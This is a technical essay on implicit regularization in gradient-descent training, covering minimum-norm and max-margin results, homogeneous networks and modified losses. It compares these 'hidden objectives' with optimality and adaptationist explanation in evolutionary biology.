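# Implicit Regularization as a Hidden Objective, and Whether It Restores Adaptationist Explanation of Neural Networks

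## Why the training loss leaves a gap, and what a hidden objective might fill

Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to select some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, though nothing in the procedure's stated goal favours them. Many researchers call it implicit bias. The subject grew out of a puzzle about neural networks. A network often has far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many settings of those numbers fit the examples perfectly, and most of those settings would do badly on new data. Yet ordinary training tends to end at settings that do well. Several theorems describe this tendency by treating training as if it also minimized a second quantity, which no programmer wrote down. Nobody has settled whether that quantity counts as an objective in a sense that would let someone explain a feature of a network as the best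 one available. Biologists have argued over a closely related question since the nineteenth century.

### Training, and the tie between zero-loss solutions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply signals on their way through the network. Training changes the parameters so as to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones across the training examples. A common choice adds up the squared differences. The standard method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. At every step the computer finds the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and shifts the parameters a little the other way:

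θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. As η goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Many of the proofs concern gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, although real training takes steps of finite size. Along gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so it keeps falling until the gradient is zero, where the parameters stop changing.

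One training example and two weights are enough to produce the puzzle. Let the input be x = (1, 2) and the target 5, and let the model be linear: it multiplies the two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. With half the squared error as the loss,

L(w₁, w₂) = ½ (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²,

every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 3) all lie on it. Give these three models the new input (2, 1), and they return 10, 7 and 1. Anyone who had to use the model would care which of them training produced, but the loss ranks none above another. Gradient descent from a given start does end at one definite point of the line.

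Larger models have the same problem. A zero-loss solution is a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a network with n parameters and d training examples, where n is larger than d, the zero-loss solutions form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, after an arbitrarily small change to the data if necessary. The idea behind the proof is that each example imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation normally removes one dimension. Two weights and one example therefore leave a line, while a million parameters and ten thousand examples leave a surface of 990,000 dimensions. At a typical point on such a surface, the loss curves upward in d directions and has no curvature in the other n − d. In the two-weight example, the loss rises if the weights move along (1, 2)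 and stays at zero if they move along (2, −1).

The theorem assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and it does not rule out that the surface is empty. Cooper showed that the surface is not empty for a class of networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples.

Counting dimensions can overstate the problem, since some flat directions only change how the network encodes the same function. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the outputs. But zero-loss solutions also differ in the functions they compute. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sampler that simulates a particle moving with friction across the loss surface until it comes to rest at a minimum. On a problem with seven training points, the sampled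 networks all passed through the points but disagreed with one another elsewhere.

### Optimality and adaptation in biology

Biologists face a similar question when they ask why an organism has the trait it has and not some other. One kind of answer, an optimality explanation, is that the trait is the best available by some criterion under given constraints. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, works through a standard case, G. A. Parker's 1978 model of how long dung flies copulate. When a female mates with two males, the second fertilizes about 80% of the eggs, and a male spends some time guarding a female before he leaves to find another. Searching and guarding together take 156 minutes on average. Longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and it is a minute lost to the search for other females. If g(c) is the number of eggs that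 c minutes of copulation fertilize, the male's rate over the whole cycle is

g(c) / (156 + c),

and the rate peaks where g′(c) = g(c)/(156 + c), that is, where one more minute brings in exactly the average for the cycle. With the curve that Parker measured, the answer is 41 minutes. The flies take about 36.

An optimality model needs a set of options (here the possible durations), a criterion for ranking them (eggs per minute), and constraints (the time budget and the diminishing returns). In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the physicist William Bialek (2026) adds that the problem has to be hard, a requirement that matters for neural networks. If randomly assembled mechanisms score well on the criterion, knowing that an organism scores well helps little in predicting how it is built.

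Rice points out that Parker's model explains the flies' behaviour only on the assumption that natural selection pushes the population toward the highest rate of fertilization and that chance and other factors do not stop it from getting there. The model's good fit with the behaviour cannot establish this on its own. An adaptationist explanation requires this further commitment, that the trait is present because a selection process favoured it for what it does.

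Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, argued that their fellow biologists took on that commitment far too easily. Spandrels are the tapering triangles that appear wherever a dome sits on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, each of the four holds a mosaic of an evangelist with a biblical river below. The dome and arches made the triangles unavoidable, but the mosaics fit them so neatly that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the pictures. Biologists now use "spandrel" for any feature that exists as a by-product of something else rather than because selection favoured it. A spandrel's present usefulness is no evidence that it arose for that use.

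The paper also objected to how adaptive explanations were tested. David Barash had put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice after, and found that the resident males' aggression declined. Barash read this as a defence against cuckoldry, which is useful only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested instead that the males had learned to recognize the dummy. Other researchers then repeated the experiment on a related species, found no anti-cuckoldry behaviour, and proposed a new adaptive story to cover both results. If a failed adaptive story is always replaced by another, no observation can count against the general approach.

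Bialek treats this more as a caution than an objection, and notes that the 1979 paper contains no calculation. Many shapes would display the mosaics well but few would hold up the dome, so Bialek considers the spandrels a good solution to the harder problem of supporting it. This is a fair point about architecture. It also defends optimality by changing the criterion, as someone who proposes a hidden objective does.

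Part of the quarrel came from running separate claims together. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, pulled them apart:

- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about the facts. Selection is so powerful, and the constraints on it so few, that one can largely predict and explain the outcomes of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about importance. Apparent design is the great question of biology and selection is the answer to it, even if selection turns out to be rare.
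- Methodological adaptationism is advice: when studying an organism, look for good design first.

None of these claims implies another. Godfrey-Smith reads Richard Dawkins as holding the explanatory claim without the empirical one, because Dawkins can accept that most molecular change is random drift without giving up anything that interests him. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, agrees that the claims are logically independent but argues that, in practice, defences of the empirical and methodological claims always rely on the explanatory one.

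Optimality modellers and their critics also disagree about constraints, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains. The modellers treat constraints as the background against which selection works, while the critics treat them as rival explanations of a trait. Much the same choice arises over how to treat a neural network's training procedure.

### "It is there because it lowers the loss"

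The pattern carries over to networks with little change. The options are the parameter settings, the criterion is the loss, and the network's architecture supplies constraints. A researcher who finds an edge detector inside an image classifier can then say it is there because it lowers the loss. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend this style of explanation for both artificial networks and brains. Their case rests on what they call the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. A system that succeeds at a very hard task therefore more or less had to have the features it has. They add that the argument fails if many dissimilar solutions exist, because the outcome is then mostly an accident of history and there is no "why" to give.

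Networks can reach zero training loss by different mechanisms. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, and no other animal does. A network that responds to the shape of cows and a network that responds to grass can both reach zero loss, so we can't use the loss to explain why training produced one rather than the other.

Novick, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, notes that "why X?" is generally short for "why X rather than Y?", and that the answer depends on the Y. Suppose a training run on the one-example model ended at (3, 1). Training lowers the loss, which explains why the run ended there rather than at (20, 20), where the output is 60 and the target is 5. But the loss is zero at both (3, 1) and (5, 0), so it can't explain why the run ended at one rather than the other.

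According to Potochnik's *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, an adequate explanation may not leave out a cause whose inclusion would drastically change the probability of the outcome. Someone who knows only that training brought the loss to zero has no reason to expect one point on the line over another, but could calculate the end point if they also knew the starting point and the update rule. "It minimizes the loss" is therefore not an adequate explanation of the weights (3, 1) by Potochnik's criterion.

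This gap weakens the empirical claim that the loss alone can account for most features of a trained network. The loss can still explain whatever all the zero-loss solutions share, which may be a good deal on a hard enough task. Methodological adaptationism about networks also survives, since asking first what a mechanism contributes to lowering the loss may still be the quickest way to understand it.

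Biology has ties too. On windy coasts, the West Indian land snail *Cerion* almost always grows a white, thick, squat shell. Gould and Lewontin count two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. They doubt it is fruitful to ask, in terms of optimal design, why snails on one island have one combination and snails on another have a different one. Near-ties may be even more common. Bialek reports that, over a wide range of conditions, a random scatter of light receptors captures only a few percent less information than the best regular lattice. Bialek also reports that image-classifying networks, too, have many directions in which their parameters can move with little effect on performance.

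For the snails, the explanation ends with their history. A training run also has a history, but a far more orderly one, because the same update rule acts at every step and an experimenter can rerun training from many starting points. "Accident" therefore poorly describes an outcome that a known rule regularly produces.

### What a hidden objective would add

Engineers can break the tie by adding an explicit regularizer to the loss. This is a penalty, such as a small multiple of w₁² + w₂², that makes training favour small weights as well as a good fit. That sum is 25 for (5, 0) and 10 for (3, 1), so the penalty favours (3, 1). In implicit regularization, training favours some zero-loss solutions over others even though nobody has added a penalty.

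A hidden objective is a function that does not appear in the training code but that the selected solution minimizes or the training path descends. In the simplest case, it is a function R, and training ends where R(θ) is smallest among all θ with L(θ) = 0. Such an R would give the optimality model the criterion it lacked for choosing among its options, which are now the zero-loss solutions. We could then explain why training reaches (3, 1) rather than (5, 0) by showing that R is lower at (3, 1).

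Neuroscientists also posit hidden objectives, though some of them dislike the practice. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) observes that when a biological structure looks suboptimal, as the mammalian eye does with its blind spot, a theorist can restore optimality by assuming a further hidden cost. *Evolution as Explanation* (2022) discusses the complaint that this makes the whole approach unfalsifiable, since one can interpret any observation in terms of optimization. The complaint has some force here, because every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 minimizes some function, such as the distance from that point. A hidden objective is therefore worth positing only if someone can write it down before seeing where training ends, and preferably if the same function still works when the data change.

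There are four positions on the theorems. The most hopeful is that hidden objectives fill the gap and restore explanation by optimality. Sceptics reply that a hidden objective only relabels the training dynamics, which are the real explanation. A stronger objection, based on impossibility proofs, is that in general no such objective exists. The fourth position is that hidden objectives exist only for particular combinations of model, loss and training procedure, under conditions that can be stated.

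## Exact results on which solution gradient descent selects

The hopeful position rests on theorems, the clearest of which concern linear models, where the endpoint of training can be derived mathematically. Some show only that the endpoint minimizes a hidden objective, while others show that training keeps improving that objective along the way. A theorem about the endpoint alone identifies an optimum but doesn't show that training pushes toward it, as selection has to in Parker's model of the dung flies.

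### Least squares

Take training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, and a linear model with weight vector w. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the gradient is

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each bracket is a number, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient at every step, so the weights always differ from their starting point w₀ by a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a vector in the span of the data.

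Suppose training ends at a zero-loss solution w*, and let v be any other zero-loss solution. Both give the same output on every training input, so (v − w*)·xᵢ = 0 for each i. The vector v − w* is therefore perpendicular to all the inputs, and so also to w* − w₀, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖v − w*‖².

The last term is positive, so v is farther from the starting point than w*. Gradient descent therefore ends at the zero-loss solution nearest its starting point. If it starts from the origin, that is the solution with the smallest norm.

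Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a version of this proof for gradient flow and points out that it characterizes the endpoint only if training reaches zero loss. Linear models meet this condition whenever some setting of the weights fits the data, because the errors then shrink exponentially. Momentum and random sampling of the examples don't change the endpoint, since their updates are still weighted sums of the inputs.

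In the model with the single input (1, 2) and target 5, every update is a multiple of (1, 2). From (0, 0), the weights move toward (1, 2), where the output w₁ + 2w₂ equals 5. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves at each step, and the weights pass through (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1.5). With the same loss and data but a start at (3, 0), the output begins at 3, and adding 0.4 × (1, 2) to the weights raises it to 5, so training ends at (3.4, 0.8).

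This also explains why a run ends at (3, 1) rather than (5, 0), which the loss could not. The run must have started somewhere on the line through (3, 1) in the direction (1, 2), for instance at (2.5, 0), which is 1.1 away from (3, 1) and 2.5 away from (5, 0).

The hidden objective here is R(w) = ‖w − w₀‖², which we can write down before training starts. It is a data-independent regularizer, meaning a function of the parameters (and perhaps the starting point) that doesn't depend on the training data. The result assumes that training adjusts w₁ and w₂ directly, since a different parameterization of the same model can lead to a different solution.

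An explicit regularizer can reproduce the result. Zhao shows that if one adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, finds the minimum and then lets λ shrink to zero, the minimum approaches the same smallest-norm solution. In the example the penalized minimum is

5/(5 + λ) × (1, 2),

which is (0.83, 1.67) for λ = 1 and (0.998, 1.996) for λ = 0.01. To match the run from (3, 0), the penalty would have to measure distance from (3, 0) instead.

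These results concern the endpoint. Along the path from the origin, the norm, which is supposedly being minimized, rises steadily from zero to √5. Nothing in the procedure reduces it. The endpoint has the smallest norm of any solution that fits the data because the updates never add a component perpendicular to the data, which is the only way a solution could exceed the minimum norm.

### Separable data and the max-margin direction

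Classification needs a different theorem. A linear classifier assigns an input x to class +1 or class −1 according to the sign of its score, w·x. Multiplying each training input by its label beforehand simplifies the notation, because a positive score then always means a correct answer. The standard loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)) for an example with score z. It approaches zero as the score grows but never reaches it.

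Suppose the data are linearly separable, so some vector u gives every training example a positive score. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the loss then has no minimum at any finite w. As w moves in the direction u, each example changes the loss at a rate equal to the slope of the logistic loss, which is negative, times the example's score under u, which is positive. These negative rates cannot sum to zero, so the gradient is never zero at a finite w. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero, which can happen only if the weights grow without limit.

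So there are no zero-loss solutions to choose among, and the weights never converge. Their direction may still converge, though, and a classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, because doubling w doubles every score without changing its sign.

The distance from an example to the classifier's boundary is its score divided by ‖w‖, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. If we scale w so that the smallest score is exactly 1, the margin becomes 1/‖w‖. Looking for the largest margin is therefore the same as solving

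minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The solution, ŵ, is the max-margin classifier, familiar in machine learning as the hard-margin support vector machine. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. As ln t grows, the first term swamps the second, and the direction of w(t) approaches the direction of ŵ. This holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small step size. Least squares has no such indifference to the start.

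Why should a sum over all the examples end up caring only about the nearest ones? The exponential loss e^(−z) has the same tail as the logistic loss and makes the mechanism easier to see. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

Σᵢ e^(−w·xᵢ) xᵢ

to the weights, so an example's contribution falls exponentially with its score. Take two examples with scores of 10 and 20. The nearer one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. By the time w has doubled in length the scores are 20 and 40, and the factor is about 485 million. In the end practically the whole update comes from the examples with the lowest scores, which are the ones nearest the boundary. Statisticians call them support vectors.

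The weights then grow as a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that determines ŵ. At the optimum of the margin problem, ŵ is a non-negative combination of the examples that score exactly 1, and all other examples score more than 1. The logarithm also comes from the exponential loss, because the updates shrink roughly like 1/t as the scores rise, and the sum of 1/t up to time t grows like ln t.

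One can solve a small case exactly. Let the label-signed examples be (1, 0) and (0, 2), with exponential loss and gradient flow from zero. The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), so the two weights evolve separately:

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁), which gives w₁ = ln(1 + t)

dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂), which gives w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

The margin problem asks for the shortest w with w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1. The solution is ŵ = (1, 0.5), so the ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.5. Training starts with a ratio of 2, because the example (0, 2) is longer and at first contributes more to the gradient. The ratio falls to about 0.65 at t = 100 and 0.55 at t = 1,000,000. For large t it is close to 0.5 + 0.69/ln t, so it does not reach 0.51 until t = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The loss is roughly 1.25/t, so it becomes negligible long before then.

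The effect of the starting point fades much sooner. If w₁ starts at 3 instead of 0, it follows ln(e³ + t), and by t = 1,000,000 the two paths differ by 0.00002.

This slowness is general. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t, while the direction and the margin approach their limits only like 1/ln t. For exceptional data sets, the direction's rate has an extra factor of ln ln t. The boundary can still be moving long after the loss has become too small to notice. The loss on held-out data may even rise, because an example on the wrong side of the limiting boundary gets a worse score as the weights grow.

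They saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theorem does not cover this network, though, and the error rate had already fallen to 9.1% by epoch 400, when the network had just about finished fitting the training set. The later growth of the margin can therefore account for at most 0.2 percentage points of the improvement.

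The theorem describes a limit that training approaches but never reaches. It also applies specifically to gradient descent. The same researchers trained a classifier on a small data set with Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately. After two million epochs, the classifier separated the data perfectly but was not approaching the max-margin direction.

### How the tail of the loss changes the answer

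The argument about support vectors relied heavily on the exponential. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) studied other losses by comparing gradient descent with the regularization path. For each bound B, this path contains the weights with the lowest loss among all weights of norm at most B. Its definition involves no training procedure, so any method that solves the constrained problem produces the same path.

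They proved that if either path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction. This holds for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, given separable data and small enough steps, and a version of the theorem also covers data that are only partly separable. The main idea is that a small enough gradient descent step on a convex function never moves the weights farther from a point whose loss is at least as low as the loss after the step. The lowest-loss weights within the ball of radius B are such a point while training stays inside the ball, so no step during that time moves the weights farther from them. The proof uses this to relate the directions of the two paths.

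This is a second match with an explicit regularizer, and it is more general than the one in least squares because it holds from any initialization. The theorem still covers only endpoints. The two paths share a limiting direction but can differ at intermediate times.

The direction depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how fast the loss falls as the score becomes large. Ji and colleagues proved that every loss with an exponential tail leads to the max-margin classifier. A loss with a polynomial tail, such as 1/z for scores above 1, also leads to a definite direction, but it may be a poor one. The slope of 1/z has size 1/z², so an example with a score of 10 contributes four times as much to the update as one with a score of 20. The factor is still four for scores of 1,000 and 2,000. As the weights grow, the update therefore never concentrates on the examples nearest the boundary, and many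 distant examples can together keep outweighing a near one.

With the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the loss 1/z, the ratio w₂/w₁ converges to about 0.79 instead of 0.5. The regularization path gives the same ratio, because minimizing 1/w₁ + 1/(2w₂) on a circle of any large radius requires (w₁/w₂)³ = 2.

To show how far the margin can fall below the maximum, Ji and colleagues put n − 1 examples at (0.1, 0.1) and one at (0.6, −0.8), all in the positive class. The largest possible margin is about 0.14 for any n. With the loss z^(−b), the margin that training reaches shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(b+1)). For the loss 1/z and 10,000 copies of the common example, that margin is about 0.01. The boundary passes close to the single example because there are so many of the others.

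They also built a loss that satisfies the conditions of their theorem but alternates between stretches of e^(−z) and 1/z, with the switching points chosen so that the direction swings back and forth forever. With that loss, even a linear model trained on separable data has no limiting direction for a hidden objective to describe.

The boundary between loss tails that lead to the max-margin direction and those that don't lies close to the polynomial tails. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradient descent still converges to the max-margin direction when the slope of the loss eventually falls faster than every power of the score. The theorem needs some technical conditions and assumes that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Among the losses analysed, those with exponential tails converge fastest when the step size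 is fixed. With the exponential loss, dividing each step by the size of the gradient makes convergence much faster, because it keeps the steps from shrinking with the loss. After t steps, the gap between the margin and its limit then shrinks like ln t/√t instead of 1/ln t. At a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 0.014 instead of 0.072.

So the large margin comes from both gradient descent and the loss. Whoever chose the logistic loss also chose the max-margin classifier, probably without intending to. The more general tendency to reach a low loss with small weights carries over from one loss to another.

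### Networks with several layers

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result from linear classifiers to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ. Many standard networks are homogeneous once their biases, the constant offsets they add to their signals, are removed. One example is a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Its order is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight.

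Scaling up the parameters still changes no prediction, so the sensible quantity to follow is the normalized margin, the smallest label-signed output divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ. It can go up and down for short periods. Lyu and Li therefore worked with a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss is

γ̃(θ) = ln(1/L(θ)) / ‖θ‖ᵏ.

γ̃ differs from the normalized margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖ᵏ for n examples, a gap that vanishes as the parameters grow. Once the loss drops below 1, which implies that every training example is classified correctly, γ̃ provably never decreases under gradient flow. At almost every moment, either γ̃ is strictly increasing or the direction of θ is constant.

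The proof splits the motion of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Homogeneity fixes the effect of lengthening: if θ grows by a small percentage, every output grows by about k times that percentage. From this it follows that lengthening alone would raise ln(1/L) at least as fast, proportionally, as it raises ‖θ‖ᵏ, so the ratio would not fall. Turning lowers the loss further and adds nothing to ‖θ‖. The result is the inequality

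d(ln γ̃)/dt ≥ k ‖dθ̂/dt‖² / (d ln‖θ‖/dt),

where θ̂ is the direction of θ. Whenever the direction changes, the smoothed margin goes up.

The smoothed margin is a hidden objective that describes the path. The theorem also covers the two-example case, because a linear classifier is homogeneous of order 1. The loss there drops below the threshold of 1 at t = 0.5. The smoothed margin is 0.80 at t = 100 and 0.86 at t = 1,000,000, approaching the maximum of 0.89. The theorem guarantees nothing before the loss falls below the threshold, so it doesn't describe the early phase in which a network learns to classify its training examples.

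Lyu and Li checked the prediction on convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the normalized margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The margin also rose in a network with biases, although the theorem does not cover such networks. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, presents this work as a model of how to draw an observable prediction from an idealized theorem. The prediction is that once the training error is zero, the normalized margin should keep rising and the last layer should turn toward a max-margin classifier. A claim about a hidden objective can be proved wrong if it yields such a prediction, which answers part of the complaint about unfalsifiability.

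The guarantee about the endpoint is weaker. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the parameters settle into, or keep returning to, is a stationary point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to a label-signed output of at least 1 on every example.

"Stationary" means that the direction satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These conditions are enough to identify the max-margin solution for a linear classifier, but in a deeper network a direction can satisfy them without having the largest margin.

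For smooth networks, an equivalent statement is that the limiting direction is exactly the max-margin solution of the linear problem we get by replacing the network with its linear approximation at that direction. But nobody could write down this linear problem without knowing where training ended. The original margin problem can be stated in advance, though it may have many stationary points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will approach.

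The 2019 results for ReLU networks hold only for gradient flow, because the proof for finite steps needs the output to vary smoothly with the parameters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the direction of the parameters converges, and Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction does converge for gradient flow on a class of functions that includes most networks in use.

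Cai and colleagues then showed that a network need not be exactly homogeneous, as long as its departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the network's output. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and these usually break the exact scaling. Once the loss falls below a stricter threshold, which depends on the size of the departure, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the direction converges to a stationary point of a margin problem. They extended these results from gradient flow to gradient descent with finite steps, under further technical conditions.

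The margin problem in their theorem concerns a simplified network, the part of the original that dominates when the parameters are very large. The parameters take an extremely long time to become large, because in a network of order k their norm grows like (ln t)^(1/k), where t is the training time. When k = 3, doubling the norm means raising the training time to roughly its eighth power.

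## The modified loss that finite training steps appear to minimize

Most of the results on norms and margins either concern gradient flow or assume steps so small that their exact size doesn't matter. But in practice, a moderately large step often produces a network that does better on new data than a small step would, even when the small step reaches a lower training loss (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021, *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*). Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, traced part of this effect to another hidden objective, which takes only a few lines to derive.

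### From steps to a modified flow

From a point θ, gradient descent moves to θ − η∇L(θ), using the gradient at θ for the whole step. Gradient flow, run for a time η from the same point, keeps updating the gradient as it goes. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. A Taylor expansion therefore puts the flow at

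θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + terms of order η³.

To leading order, the two procedures end up (η²/2)H∇L apart. The gradient shrinks on the way down into a valley, but gradient descent is still using the old, larger gradient, so it goes a little too far.

Numerical analysts usually ask how far a computer's steps stray from the true solution of an equation. Backward error analysis looks instead for a different equation whose true solution passes through the steps, or at least closer to them. Here that means adding a correction ηf₁ to the flow. Over a time η the correction shifts the parameters by η²f₁, which cancels the gap if f₁ = −½H∇L. By the chain rule, H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖². The correction is therefore a gradient too, and the corrected flow is

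dθ/dt = −∇( L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² ).

The function in brackets is the modified loss. Its second term penalizes steep places, and larger steps make the penalty stronger.

The simplest check uses a single weight w with loss L = aw²/2 and a step size for which ηa = 0.1. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow on L over the same time multiplies it by e^(−0.1) = 0.9048. The modified loss is (a/2)(1 + ηa/2)w², and flow on it multiplies w by e^(−0.105) = 0.9003. Using the modified loss therefore reduces the gap from gradient descent from 0.0048 to 0.0003. If we halve the step size, the two gaps shrink to 0.0012 and 0.00004, about a quarter and an eighth of their previous sizes.

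In general, the error of a single step is of order η² for plain gradient flow and η³ for flow on the modified loss. A fixed length of training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated errors are of order η and η², respectively.

Barrett and Dherin derive a limit on the step sizes for which the approximation is good, though they could not calculate it for real networks. Their experiments suggest that much of the range people use falls within this limit. The expansion fails when steps are so large that each one jumps across the valley (ηa > 1 in the example), because a flow would stop at the bottom instead of crossing it.

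### The tie remains

The gradient is zero at every zero-loss solution, so the penalty is zero there too. The modified loss is therefore exactly zero at all of these solutions and, like the training loss, doesn't rank one above another. Barrett and Dherin note that the two losses have the same global minima. The penalty can affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path training takes.

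In linear least squares, training ends at the solution nearest its starting point whatever the step size, as long as it converges.

The path does matter in a model that Barrett and Dherin use, whose output is the input times the product of two weights, a and b. With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²,

and the zero-loss solutions form the curve ab = 1. In simulations, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to solutions closer to the origin. The reason becomes clear if we follow the quantity a² − b². Gradient flow never changes it, whereas a step of gradient descent multiplies it by exactly

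1 − η²(ab − 1)².

The two weights therefore become more nearly equal in size while there is still error to correct, and the effect is stronger with a larger step. From the start (2, 0), gradient flow ends at (2.06, 0.49), and gradient descent with η = 0.2 ends at (2.02, 0.50). The sum a² + b² is 4.47 at the first solution and 4.32 at the second. In this model that sum is the curvature of the loss across the solution curve, so the second solution is slightly flatter. Gradient flow on the modified loss reproduces the shrinking factor up to terms of order η³.

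We can use the modified loss to predict which way the step size shifts the result of training and roughly how far, but the result also depends on where training began. The modified loss is a hidden objective for the path training takes, but it can't rank zero-loss solutions.

Barrett and Dherin observed the same tendency in networks that classify digits and photographs. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients, flatter minima and higher test accuracy. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also raised accuracy.

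### Minibatches and the order they come in

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples called a minibatch. Smith and colleagues worked out the modified loss for this method, assuming that every epoch uses each minibatch exactly once.

Two minibatches, with losses L₁ and L₂, are enough to show the idea. The first step shifts the parameters by −η∇L₁. The second step uses a gradient from the shifted point, which adds an extra η²H₂∇L₁ to the total movement, where H₂ is the Hessian of L₂. In the opposite order the extra term is η²H₁∇L₂. The average of the two is

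(η²/2)(H₂∇L₁ + H₁∇L₂) = (η²/2) ∇(∇L₁·∇L₂),

which is a gradient. With m minibatches, every order has a reverse that it can be paired with in the same way. The average position after one epoch, taken over all possible orders, then follows the flow on

L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

where L is the mean of the minibatch losses. The penalty equals η/4 times the squared size of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradients around it. Stochastic gradient descent thus tends to avoid places where the minibatches disagree about which way to go. If the model can fit every example, all the minibatch gradients are zero at a zero-loss solution and the tie again remains. Otherwise the penalty can move the minima themselves.

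This modified loss describes an average over runs, and Smith and colleagues are clear that it doesn't describe the path of each one. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, calculated what happens when two minibatches come in a fixed order. The corrected flow then contains an additional term proportional to

H₂∇L₁ − H₁∇L₂.

This is the Lie bracket of the two gradients, which measures the effect of batch order. Reversing the order changes its sign, so averaging removes it. The bracket is the gradient of a function only if H₁ and H₂ commute, that is, if H₁H₂ = H₂H₁. In linear regression with one example per batch, this requires the two inputs to be parallel or perpendicular. For almost any other pair, even the first correction for a single run does not come from a modified loss.

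Smith and colleagues found that an individual run follows the modified loss to the same accuracy as the average does if a second epoch goes through the same minibatches in reverse order. They also acknowledge that the theory requires the step size times the number of minibatches to be small, which is an extreme assumption because an epoch usually has many minibatches.

Researchers nevertheless use the result as a tool. In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) treat the modified loss as the objective that training really optimizes. They trained networks on random pieces of a large graph, either taking a step after each piece or adding up the gradients from all the pieces and taking a single step. The single step removes the variance penalty. With plain stochastic gradient descent, test accuracy was 77.7% with the penalty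 and 70.9% without it.

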